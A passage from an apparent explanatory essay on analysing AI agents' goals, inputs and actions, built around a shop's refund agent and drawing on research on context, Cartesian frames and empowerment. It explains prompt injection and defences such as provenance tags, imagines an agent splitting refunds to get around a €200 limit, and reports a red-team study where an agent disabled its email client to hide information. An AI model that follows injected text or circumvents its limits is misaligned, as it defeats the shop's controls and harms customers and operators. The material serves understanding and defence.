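| It reached the system | The payment entry appeared in the model's text before the decision | A log of inputs |
| It affected the choice | The agent refused because of the entry | Repeated runs with the entry removed |

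A fact can exist where the system has no way to find it. In *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), a developer must write a retail support agent's rules from a package of company records, but only a simulated manager knows a few of the rules. The developer can't find these by searching the records, but might learn them by asking the manager. "Could obtain" has this everyday sense here, which is looser than the formal definition of "observable" in control theory.

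A fact that the system could obtain may still not reach the model. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) defines the input context as the complete sequence of tokens available to the model when it produces an output. The refund agent can look up a payment history in a database, but the history enters the input context only if the agent searches for it.

Information in a model's context may not stay there. Scaffolds often replace a long history with a summary, and *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) shows a case where the summary omitted four facts that the agent had already verified, so the model had to guess. OpenAI also shortens very long ChatGPT conversations, and users may not know which parts the model can still see. An investigator therefore needs the exact text the model received when it made the decision, because a record of the whole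 conversation may contain facts that were no longer in the context.

### What a log of inputs proves

Suppose the agent refuses the kettle refund, and the log shows that the text given to the model before the refusal included the March payment. This proves that the agent received that fact, but not that the fact affected its decision. The return period had also ended, and the agent may have refused for that reason alone.

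The log is stronger evidence when the entry is missing. In that case the agent can't have refused because of the March payment, unless another input carried the same information.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, explain why reading a log isn't enough. Scaffolds can record that a tool returned a result, but whether a later step depended on that result is a question about what would have happened without it. Answering it takes further work, such as replaying the run with the item removed. In the notation of the decision process, the investigator compares

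π(refuse | h) with π(refuse | h′)

where h is the real history and h′ is the same history without the March payment. Since the model chooses partly at random, each version needs many runs. If the agent refuses in 19 of 20 runs with the entry and in 4 of 20 without it, the entry almost certainly mattered. If it refuses in 19 of 20 either way, the expired return period may have been enough by itself, and the investigator should repeat the comparison with a date inside the period.

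Wang and colleagues rank an agent's own explanation of its actions as the weakest kind of evidence about what influenced them, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions. They also distinguish between information that influences an action and information that supports it, since a false memory can cause a refund without justifying it.

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, accept this limit in their benchmark, SafeActBench. They check whether the necessary evidence was available before each action, and make no claim about what the model relied on. In one example, an agent must refund a duplicate charge. Reading $49.99 on one charge doesn't establish the amount of another, even if the two turn out to be equal. An agent could therefore refund the right charge for the right amount and still fail because it never checked. Comparing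 only the final state of a database would miss this failure.

### How agents use what they receive

Lin and colleagues tested five models, each with two scaffolds. When the researchers supplied the situation and asked whether to allow, block or defer an action, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code answered correctly in 97.7% of cases. When it had to investigate and act for itself, it succeeded in 60% to 66% of cases, depending on the type of task. GLM-5.2 in its own scaffold also scored 97.7% when given the situation, but only 12% to 34% on the interactive tasks.

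In many of these failures, the agent stopped investigating or acted before it had the relevant facts. Once agents had the evidence for a single action, they usually carried it out correctly.

Other studies find that agents have more trouble using evidence than obtaining it. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) audited 100 failed attempts by twelve models and traced 72 of them mainly to mishandled evidence about what the task required. In 21, the agent ran a check that printed the violation, but none of its four submissions fixed it. In another 25, the agent replaced a documented rule with one of its own. Since the audit covered only failures, it doesn't show how often agents use evidence well.

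*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) reports a similar pattern in diagnostic work, where agents usually found the evidence that would distinguish the right diagnosis from a wrong one but often failed to act on it. To find out why, the researchers gave seven models the same records from 43 real investigations, each cut off just before the diagnosis.

The mistake can be visible in the agent's own output. In case studies of agents that answer geographic questions, *LiveGeo* (2026) describes agents that repeat a relevant fact and then commit to an answer that contradicts it. The refund agent would make the same mistake if it wrote "this kettle was refunded in March" and then refunded it again. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses the term "context miss" for failures to use available information, including cases where the agent claims the information is missing.

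### Long inputs

Longer inputs make some of these problems worse. On *LEAPS* (2026), a test of how models handle long inputs, performance fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Models still recalled stated facts fairly well, but keeping track of something that changes got steadily harder, because one missed step spoils the result. A refund agent might therefore find an order number in a long conversation but lose track of what the shop still owes after a partial refund, a return and a cancelled credit.

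*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes web agents whose success rate fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task appeared within a longer history. The necessary information was still in the model's input. The agents failed mainly because they lost track of the objective and got stuck in loops, which resembles goal drift more than poor recall.

Length may not be the main cause, however. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents given their unaltered history, a compressed version or a version padded with extra text. With the unaltered history, the odds of success fell by about 36% each time the number of steps doubled. Padding lowered success overall but left this rate of decline about the same, while compression increased the decline to about 50%. The study concludes that the damage comes from carrying out many dependent steps, and that simply cutting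 the history is likely to backfire.

Belcak and colleagues take a more favourable view of short inputs. Developers have good reason to want them, since generating text with a context window of 256,000 tokens can cost 3.6 to 7 times as much as with one of 16,000. In tests with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol, frequent summarising kept the input short with little or no loss of accuracy. The two studies probably reached different conclusions because they shortened the text in different ways. Belcak and colleagues kept long source material where the agent could reread parts of it, so the agent could still recover facts that had been dropped from its input.

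### Looking before acting

An agent's knowledge often depends on its earlier choices. Russell and Norvig give the example of a pedestrian who crosses a busy road without looking, and so perceives no truck. Crossing this way is irrational even under a definition of rationality that relies on past perceptions, because the pedestrian could have looked first. An agent therefore has no excuse for missing something it could easily have looked for. Philosophers discuss the human version as culpable ignorance.

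For the refund agent, one can put a price on looking. Suppose 20% of €60 claims are false, and wrongly refusing a customer costs the shop €100 in lost business. Without a check, the average losses are

paying: 0.2 × €60 = €12

refusing: 0.8 × €100 = €80

so an agent that doesn't look should pay. If searching past payments exposes half of the false claims, the average loss falls to 0.1 × €60 = €6. The search is therefore worth €6 per claim, and the agent should make it whenever it costs less than that.

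On a €2 claim, the same search is worth only 20 cents, so paying without a check may be rational. But *MemEvoBench* lists automatic approval of small claims as a risk because it can encourage abuse. A calculation for a single claim leaves out how customers may behave once they learn that the shop pays small claims without checking.

Refusing without investigating is no better than acting without investigating. When an agent shouldn't act, Lin and colleagues require it to investigate far enough to establish why, and then stop. Without this requirement, a refund agent could avoid every false payment by refusing everyone.

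*EpiSEM-Bench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both errors with 300 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair had the same request and tools but differed in facts, such as a payment limit, that made the action permissible in one and prohibited in the other. The researchers removed these facts from the ordinary tool results and offered an audit tool that would return them on request.

All ten models took fewer prohibited actions when they had the audit tool, but some used it much less consistently than others. Obtaining the facts also didn't guarantee the right action. Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-31B-IT completed most permissible tasks but also frequently carried out prohibited ones when they had all the evidence from the start.

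### When an input acts like a goal

The three-part description lists goals and inputs separately, but the language model receives both in one sequence of text. If a document contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it as if it came from the shop, a problem called prompt injection.

Telephone networks once had a similar weakness. They carried control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could imitate the signals. Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that a redesign, which became standard in the 1980s, moved the signals to a separate channel.

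In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models don't cleanly separate instructions from data. Databases can process the two differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. He thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection.

Labels inside the text only partly help a model identify its source. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) found that models judge the source of a text by how it sounds, even when its label gives a different source.

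Keeping goals and inputs apart is awkward because the distinction is clear to the analyst but nothing in the model enforces it. In *SafeAgent*, for example, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) write an agent's policy as π(aₜ | u, τₜ₋₁), with separate terms for the user's instruction (u) and the record of earlier actions and observations (τₜ₋₁).

An injected instruction doesn't change the goal the shop assigned, but it may change the goal the agent pursues. Some inputs should change the pursued goal. If the shop tells its agent to follow the returns policy on a certain web page, that instruction gives the page authority. OpenAI's rules allow such delegation, but otherwise require the agent to treat instructions in tool results and quoted text as information only.

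The scaffold can record where each input came from. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* proposes tagging each piece of text with the channel, person and device behind it, and having summaries inherit the tags of whatever they summarise. With these records, an analyst can tell the shop's instruction from a text that imitates it, and so keep goals and inputs separate in the description, even though the model may still confuse them.

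To prevent harm, something outside the model has to act on the tags. David C recommends giving a model that processes someone's text only that person's privileges. The Agents Rule of Two, a security guideline, also restricts what agents that read untrusted text may do. Applied strictly, David C's rule would stop the refund agent from paying anyone, because customers can't issue their own refunds. The shop could instead have ordinary code check each payment, for example by confirming that the order belongs to the customer and hasn't already been refunded.

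A tag can correctly identify who wrote a statement even if the statement is false. *SPA* notes that an input that contains no instruction can still do damage by supplying a wrong value, such as a false bank account. If a ticket comment mentions a promised refund, the tag can show that the customer wrote the comment, but the agent still has to ask the staff whether anyone in the shop promised the refund.

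## Actions: what the system can do and control

According to its description, the refund agent can refund up to €200. This may mean that the payment tool rejects larger amounts, that the shop's written rules forbid them, or just that nobody has seen the agent attempt one. Only the first would stop a mistaken or manipulated agent from refunding more. Being able to pay refunds also doesn't mean the agent can do what the shop wants, which is to compensate only customers with valid complaints.

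### Four meanings of "can do"

| Meaning | In the refund agent | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Technically possible | Refund any amount the payment tool accepts | Inspect the tool's permissions and try it on a test account |
| Permitted | Refund up to €200 | Read the written rules |
| Likely to occur to the agent | Split a €300 refund into two payments | Run many tests |
| Controllable outcome | Whether the customer gets money | Work out what follows from each choice in each situation |

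These lists overlap, but none contains all the others. The shop's rules may permit a replacement kettle even though the agent has no tool to order one. An agent may also attempt things that are technically impossible. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that small language models working on *τ-bench* often made up invalid tool calls, which only produced error messages.

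The same study shows how much an agent's scaffold can affect which actions it thinks of taking. The researchers ran agents on the administration pages of a simulated shop and switched off the automatic login. To do any work, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and type them in. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs when the scaffold let it remember the previous step. Without that memory it failed to log in, and so did the smaller GPT-4o-mini. All three agents had the same pages and keyboard, so each could technically have logged in. The test doesn't show whether the agents that failed never thought of looking for a password or tried and failed. Newer models would probably do better.

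Testing can show that an agent will take an action, but it is weaker evidence that the agent won't. Suppose that in 1% of conversations the agent splits a refund to get around the limit. The chance that this never happens in 300 test runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A shop that handles 10,000 complaints a month would then have about 100 split refunds a month, despite the clean test.

### Why no one can list every possible action

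Even "reply" covers an enormous number of actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens. An analyst can still group them under one heading, because most replies to a customer have broadly similar effects.

Grouping works much less well for a code interpreter, a tool that runs whatever program the model writes. "Run code" could mean adding up an invoice, emailing every customer or deleting the order database, depending on what the machine can access. Reading each program before it runs helps but can't always reveal what it will do. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish, and much else about a program's behaviour is undecidable for similar reasons. Web browsers and command lines raise the same problem because each gives access to many other tools.

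It is more practical to list limits on the programs, such as which files, accounts and network addresses they can reach and how much they can spend. If the interpreter runs on an isolated machine that holds a copy of a single order, even the worst program can damage only that copy. This limits the possible actions without naming them, which also matters for the inventories companies draw up for legal purposes.

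The limits on an agent's actions can change during a run. In the login experiment, an agent that found the password gained access to pages it could not open before. A list of permissions from the start of the run would have omitted these pages, unless the analyst had also asked which passwords the agent could find.

### Reversibility and reach

Analysts can't list every action a system could take, but they can grade the ones they know about by how easily someone can undo them (reversibility) and how many people or systems they affect (reach).

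| Action | Reversibility | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Search past payments | Nothing to undo | One customer's data |
| Escalate a complaint | Staff can hand it back | One customer and one employee |
| Refund €60 | The shop must ask for the money back | One customer |
| Reply | The shop can send a correction, but the customer has already read the message | Usually one customer |
| Run a program that can edit the order database | Depends on the backups | Every customer |

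A shop could let the agent search freely but require a person's approval before it runs a program on the database. But an action's grade depends on its content and circumstances. Most replies are harmless, but one that reveals another customer's address cannot be undone. A deleted file is easy to restore until the last backup expires.

An agent's reach also depends on how often it repeats an action. One mistaken refund costs the shop €60, but the same mistake in 1,000 conversations costs €60,000. A rule that checks each payment separately would not detect this, so the shop also needs a limit on the total amount refunded.

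### Ensuring, preventing and observing

Grading actions says how much damage they could do, but not whether the agent can bring about a particular result. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of slides from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives exact definitions for this. A Cartesian frame has three parts:

C = (A, E, ·)

Here A is the set of the agent's options, E is the set of possible environment states, and the dot is a function that maps an option a and a state e to an outcome, a · e. Garrabrant calls the outcomes "possible worlds". An option can be a whole plan, such as "pay if the parcel is lost", so A contains more than the single actions in the decision process. In a paper also called *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) describe a frame as a generalised decision matrix, with a row for each option and a column for each state.

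Let S be a set of outcomes that share some property, such as all those in which the shop pays. The definitions are then:

- The agent can ensure S if it has an option a for which a · e is in S, whatever the state e.
- It can prevent S if it has an option a for which a · e is outside S, whatever the state e.
- It can control S if it can both ensure and prevent it.
- It can observe S if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, it also has an option that gives the same outcome as a₀ whenever the result is in S and the same outcome as a₁ whenever it isn't.

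Under the last definition, observing something means being able to make one's choice depend on it. This is stricter than receiving information. An order record may appear in the model's text, but if the agent can't act differently because of it, the agent doesn't observe the parcel's state in this sense.

The definitions take the set of options as given, so an analyst has to decide which meaning of "can do" to use. An analyst who fills A with everything technically possible learns what the agent could bring about if it ignored the rules, while one who includes only permitted options learns what it can achieve while obeying them. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss the statistician Leonard Savage's "small worlds", decision problems whose acts, states and outcomes the agent knows. A frame restricted to options that occur to the agent would be a small world, and the best choice in it may not be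 the best choice overall.

### The refund decision as a matrix

Suppose a customer says that a parcel never arrived. The parcel was either lost, in which case the agent should pay, or delivered, in which case it should refuse. In the table, the agent can use the last two options only if it has the order record, which we assume for now always gives the parcel's true state.

| Option | Parcel lost | Parcel delivered |
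|---|---|---|
| Pay | Paid, correct | Paid, wrong |
| Refuse | Refused, wrong | Refused, correct |
| Pay only if lost | Paid, correct | Refused, correct |
| Pay only if delivered | Refused, wrong | Paid, wrong |

Without the record, the agent can only choose "pay" or "refuse". It controls whether money is paid, because "pay" ensures payment and "refuse" prevents it. It doesn't control whether the decision is correct, because each row contains one correct outcome and one wrong one, so neither choice ensures or prevents a correct decision.

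The record adds the other two rows. "Pay only if lost" ensures a correct decision and "pay only if delivered" prevents one, so correctness is now controllable. The parcel's state is also now observable, because for any two of the four options, the agent has an option that follows one if the parcel was lost and the other if it was delivered. The payment tool is unchanged, which shows that better inputs can expand what a system controls without new basic actions.

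Paying only when the parcel was delivered would be an absurd policy, but the agent must have that option to control correctness as defined here. With only the first three options, it could ensure a correct decision but not prevent one. A shop that wants correct decisions should therefore care mainly about what the agent can ensure. The ability to do otherwise matters more when assigning blame for a bad outcome.

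Adding options never reduces what an agent can ensure or prevent, because the agent still has all its old options. But it can reduce what the agent observes. Suppose the shop adds a tool that cancels deliveries in transit. Whether a parcel arrives now depends partly on the agent, so it is no longer a fact about the environment that the agent can simply respond to.

### Why nothing is both observable and controllable

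The cancelled delivery is an example of a general result. If the environment has at least one state, no property is both observable and controllable. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the agent can both observe and control S, and let e be any state of the environment.
2. Since the agent can ensure S, it has an option a₀ for which a₀ · e is in S. Since it can prevent S, it has an option a₁ for which a₁ · e is outside S.
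3. Since it can observe S, it has an option a that matches a₁ if the outcome is in S and a₀ if it isn't.
4. If a · e is in S, then it equals a₁ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, then it equals a₀ · e, which is in S. Both cases are contradictions, so S can't be both observable and controllable.

In the refund matrix, the agent observes whether the parcel is lost and controls whether money is paid. It cannot make the payment depend on whether the payment happens, because an option such as "pay only if I don't pay" contradicts itself.

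This is consistent with the refund agent receiving a confirmation after it pays, because by then the payment is no longer one of its choices. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the 2020 post that opens Garrabrant's series on the theory, suggests that this gives frames something like an order in time, since the facts an agent observes must come before the facts it controls. A frame for the refund agent's next decision would draw the line between agent and environment in a different place, with the completed payment in the environment.

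Oddly, the definitions also count an agent with only one option as observing everything. The only possible pair of options is that option and itself, so its choice trivially satisfies every condition. A program that refuses every claim would count as observing whether each parcel was lost, even if it read nothing. Observability in this sense is informative only when the agent has a real choice.

### What all-or-nothing control leaves out

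Control in a Cartesian frame must hold in every state of the environment, however unlikely. Suppose we add a state in which the shop's systems are down and the outcome is the same whatever the agent chooses. The agent then controls nothing, because it can't prevent any property that includes that outcome or ensure any property that excludes it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* makes the same point with a meteor that strikes before the agent is born, and suggests asking what the agent controls assuming there is no meteor.

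For the refund agent, the obvious assumption is that the payment system works, which is reasonable if failures are rare but less so if they are common. If order records are wrong one time in a hundred, the agent doesn't control correctness by the strict definition, but it is still much better off than an agent with no records. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the addition of probabilities to future work.

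*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (Marks, 2024) proposes a looser condition, "manageability". A property is manageable if the agent has an option that brings it about with at least a chosen probability θ, given how other agents behave. If records are right 99% of the time, correctness is manageable at θ = 0.95 but not at θ = 0.999. This is closer to how a shop owner would think, but a property still counts as either manageable or not, depending on the chosen threshold.

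Frames also don't account for effort. An option that takes one tool call counts the same as one that takes 500, although an agent may run out of time or lose track of the task before it finishes the longer one. Frames describe what an agent could do if it chose freely, and don't predict what it will choose.

### Empowerment

A graded alternative comes from research on animals and robots. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, measure an agent's influence by its "empowerment", which is the most information that its actions could carry through the environment to its own later inputs. For a single action A and a later input O, the formula is

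empowerment = max over p(a) of [H(O) − H(O | A)]

H(O) is the uncertainty about the later input, and H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Both are in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions, p(a), so it describes what the agent could do rather than what it usually does. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity, because it also gives the most information a noisy telephone line can carry.

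When each action has one certain result, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart (Salge, Glackin and Polani, *Empowerment*, 2013). If paying, refusing and escalating each produce a different confirmation, the refund agent has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. If the scaffold returns "request received" in all three cases, it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, even though paying still moves the shop's money. Counting only the results the agent can tell apart suits a theory of how an organism chooses its actions, but it could badly mislead a shop that wants to know what damage an agent can do. An analyst can avoid the problem by measuring the effect on the shop's accounts rather than on the agent's inputs.

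Empowerment also gives a more detailed answer to the refund question. Suppose the agent's only later input is an audit that reports whether its decision was correct. If a fraction q of the customers who say their parcel never arrived are telling the truth, then paying without looking is correct with probability q and refusing is correct with probability 1 − q. The agent's empowerment over correctness is

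1 − H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

| Situation | Empowerment over correctness |
|---|---|
| No record; half of the parcels are lost | 0 bits |
| No record; nine in ten are lost | 0.53 bits |
| Record right nine times in ten; half are lost | 0.53 bits |
| Record always right | 1 bit |

The Cartesian frame shows only that the agent lacks control in the first three situations, whereas empowerment distinguishes between them. When half of the parcels are lost, paying and refusing are equally likely to be right, so the choice makes no difference to the audit. When nine in ten are lost, paying is usually right and refusing is usually wrong, so the agent has some influence even without the record.

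Klyubin and colleagues show that more information about the situation never lowers empowerment, since the agent can always ignore the extra information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty. In their simplest example, a controller can either keep or flip a 0 or 1. It can't make the result more predictable without reading the value, but if it reads the value, it can produce a 1 every time. The refund decision has the same structure. When half of the parcels are lost, a perfect record carries one bit about the parcel, and empowerment over correctness rises from 0 to 1. When nine in ten are lost, the record carries only 0.47 bits, and empowerment rises by that amount, from 0.53 to 1.

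These results assume that the agent makes the best use of what it knows. The studies of long inputs found that a language model may do worse with more text, so an extra record could increase the agent's theoretical control but still lead to worse decisions.

More inputs also give other people more influence over the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's plasticity as how far its inputs can shape what it does, and shows that this equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. The paper also proves that an agent's plasticity and its empowerment can be in tension. If the refund agent can read customers' messages, it can respond to their complaints, but customers can also influence what it pays.

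### Measuring influence in practice

Calculating empowerment exactly requires knowing the probability of every result of every action, which is infeasible for an agent that writes text. Song and colleagues therefore estimate a related quantity, "effective empowerment", from records of agents at work. It measures how much information an agent's actual choices provide about later states, so it covers what the agent does rather than the most it could do. The estimates correlated well (0.80 to 0.94) with the correct values in two small games where those values could be calculated directly.

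The method can flag important actions that nobody listed in advance. In the login experiment, typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored about −0.09. True empowerment can't be negative, so the negative score comes from approximation error. A monitor could use a jump in the score to detect that an agent had gained access to new parts of a system.

The scores are less reliable as a measure of useful ability. Song and colleagues tested three sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on *τ-bench*. On the airline tasks, larger models did better and had higher empowerment scores, from 0.59 for the smallest to 0.74 for the largest. On the retail tasks, where the models passed only 3% to 7% of the time, the smaller ones had higher empowerment scores. Their invalid tool calls produced many different error messages, and the method counted this variety as influence.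 In another test, 40% of one model's runs left the simulated copy of Reddit for real websites. This raised its score even though it failed the tasks.

Effective empowerment can understate what a reliable agent controls. Suppose the refund agent always pays when the parcel is lost and always refuses when it was delivered. Anyone who knows the parcel's state can predict the decision, so the decision adds no information and effective empowerment for that choice is zero. The original definition gives the choice one bit because it considers every way the agent could have chosen.

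Neither version accounts for whether the influence serves any purpose. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, illustrate this with a person who has one of four goals and an assistant that decides which of the person's controls work. In one arrangement, the person can flip any one of seven switches, or none, at each of three steps. The switches are unrelated to any goal, but empowerment is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. In the other arrangement, the switches don't work but the person can reach any of the four goals. There are 13 distinguishable histories, one for each combination of goal and step plus one for reaching no goal, so empowerment is only log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore choose the arrangement with the working switches, even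 though they are unrelated to the person's goal.

The same would be true of a refund agent that could mark each complaint with one of 512 colours but couldn't pay anyone. It would have 9 bits of empowerment but no way to settle a complaint. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure of how likely the person would be to achieve each goal on a list if they tried. This measure ranks the two arrangements correctly, but someone has to write the list. If the refund agent's list left out "pay a friend of the developer", the measure wouldn't show that the agent could do it.

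## Where the system ends and its surroundings begin

So far, "the refund agent" has meant a language model with its scaffold and tools. It could also mean the model alone, or the shop's whole refund operation, including its staff. The goals, inputs and actions differ in each case, so a three-part description has to specify where the system ends.

### Three descriptions of the refund agent

| Part | Model alone | Model, scaffold and tools | Whole refund operation |
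|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned goal | Follow the instructions in its text | Settle complaints under the shop's written rules | Compensate customers with valid complaints at a reasonable cost |
| Inputs | Text, including tool results and notes from memory | Customers' messages; sometimes order records | Complaints by any route; returned goods; letters from banks |
| Actions | Produce text | Reply; refund up to €200; escalate | Refund any amount; replace goods; change the written rules; switch the agent off |
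| Environment | Scaffold, tools, staff, customers | Staff, customers, the shop's databases | Customers, banks, manufacturers |

The role of the €200 limit depends on where the boundary is drawn. If the system is the model alone, it can write a request for €5,000, and the payment tool that rejects it is part of the model's environment. If the system includes the tool, the limit restricts what the system can do. If the system is the whole operation, including the manager, the limit is a rule that the manager could quickly change.

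Some inputs and actions become internal when the system boundary is drawn more widely. Notes from memory are an input to the model, but the scaffold stores them, so they are internal to the model and scaffold together. Escalating a complaint hands it to someone outside the agent, but that transfer is internal to the operation as a whole.

Measurements also depend on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose the model makes the wrong decision on 10 of every 100 complaints, a check in the scaffold blocks four of those decisions, and staff correct another three. The error rate is then 10% for the model, 6% for the agent and 3% for the operation. A shop that buys the same agent but has no staff to check its work should expect an error rate of 6%.

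For similar reasons, Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, attribute every reported result to a whole configuration:

S = (M, H, E, U)

Here M is the model, H is the harness (the paper's word for the scaffold), E is the environment, and U is the person or institution that delegates the task. U does not include people who only bear the consequences, such as the customer with the broken kettle.

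### Choosing where to draw the line

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), offers the general rule that whatever the agent can't change at will belongs to its environment. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore outside the agent, and so is the calculation of its reward, even if a computer inside the robot does it. The agent may still know a great deal about its environment.

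Applied strictly, this rule puts the refund agent's scaffold and payment tool outside the system, because the model can only send them text. But the chapter also allows the boundary to be drawn in different places for different purposes. A driver's actions could be muscle twitches, turns of the steering wheel, forces on the tyres or choices of destination, and the chapter raises the question of whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these. In practice, choosing the inputs, actions and rewards for a task also sets the boundary. A developer comparing two language models should draw it around the model, because everything else stays the same. A shop owner who wants to know how much false claims cost should draw it around the whole operation.

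Where we draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings can determine whether a mistake counts as the system's fault. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, notes that researchers may count a preprocessing step as part of either the agent or its environment. This choice changes basic quantities such as the value function, which gives the expected future reward from each situation.

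Suppose the refund agent's scaffold summarises long complaints and leaves out the purchase date. If the summariser is outside the system boundary, two complaints with the same summary are identical inputs, and the model can only treat them alike. If it is inside, the system received both dates and lost them. Russell and Norvig excused agents for ignoring what they couldn't perceive, which here excuses the model alone but not the model and scaffold together.

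*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that whether something is an agent depends on a frame of reference. The frame specifies the system's boundary, what counts as the source of an action, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. The paper notes that even under the causal test for agents, whether a system counts as an agent can depend on which variables are chosen.

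*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective, not an objective feature of a system. This objection isn't decisive, because a car's speed also depends on a frame of reference and people can still measure it. But physics has exact rules for converting speeds between frames, whereas Abel and colleagues have none for agency and leave open how to choose a frame. A three-part description doesn't need to settle these questions as long as it states its boundary.

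An analyst can also draw a separate boundary around each component. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) treats the language model, the software around it and each tool as separate agents, each responsible for what it accepts from the others. If the model requests an absurd refund, the surrounding software is responsible for acting on the request, because it could have refused. This approach helps an analyst find the steps where something could have stopped a mistake. But it uses the word "agent" loosely, since surrounding software that runs every correctly formatted request has no choice to make unless someone programs one into it.

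### Embedded agency

Wherever we draw the boundary between a system and its environment, describing the system by its goals, inputs and controllable actions assumes that the two affect each other only through those inputs and actions. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the problems that arise when this assumption is false.

"Embedded Agency" compares two characters, Alexei, who is playing a video game, and Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller and can hold all of it in his mind. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Standard theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei, although real agents are in Emmy's position.

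The purest version of Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, which considers every environment a computer could simulate. No computer could run AIXI, so it can't be part of any environment it considers. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to state AIXI's alleged failures as an embedded agent precisely and to prove that they occur.

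Demski and Garrabrant list four features of embedded agents. Each conflicts with something that the three-part description takes for granted.

| Feature of an embedded agent | Assumption it breaks | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| It has no well-defined input and output channels | The lists of inputs and actions cover every link between system and environment | Copies of it make the same decisions without exchanging messages |
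| It is smaller than its environment | The system can work out the best action from its goal and inputs | It can't foresee every way customers might exploit the rules |
| It can reason about itself and change itself | Its goal, inputs and actions stay the same while it runs | It edits the file that holds its instructions |
| It consists of the same kind of parts as its environment | The environment affects it only through inputs, and it has one goal | A technician replaces its model overnight; a fraud checker inside it works against the rest |

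*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) makes the difference in size between an agent and its environment precise. It simulates the agent within the environment, so the environment must have more capacity than the agent.

When an agent has copies, it can be unclear which actions it controls. If a shop runs a thousand copies of its refund agent and one accepts a certain excuse, the others probably will too. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent with an exact copy might count as controlling one action or both, depending on where we draw the boundary around it.

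*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of idealised agents that predict their own actions as well as their inputs. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Under classical game theory, each should defect. However, an agent that expects its copy to match its choice has a reason to cooperate.

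An agent's knowledge of itself can also make its list of actions harder to interpret. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code, which first searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. It seems that no such proof could exist, but given enough time the agent finds one:

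1. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".
2. If P has a proof, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
3. P is then true. The agent does get $5, and it never takes the $10. In logic, an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, states that if one can prove this about a statement, one can prove the statement itself.
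5. P therefore has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

An outside analyst avoids this trap by imagining a different agent that takes the $10 in the same situation. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge that anyone who writes down a decision problem has already separated the agent from the world. The puzzle therefore matters for theories of how an agent should reason about itself, and much less for a shop manager describing a refund agent from outside.

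### Systems that change themselves

Agents that can alter themselves pose a more practical problem. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make a small group of agents fail. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that keeps an agent's personality, operating instructions and memory in text files, all of which these agents could edit. One agent was trying to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email client. It never reliably checked that the information was gone. Disabling the client also removed both an action and an input from the agent's description.

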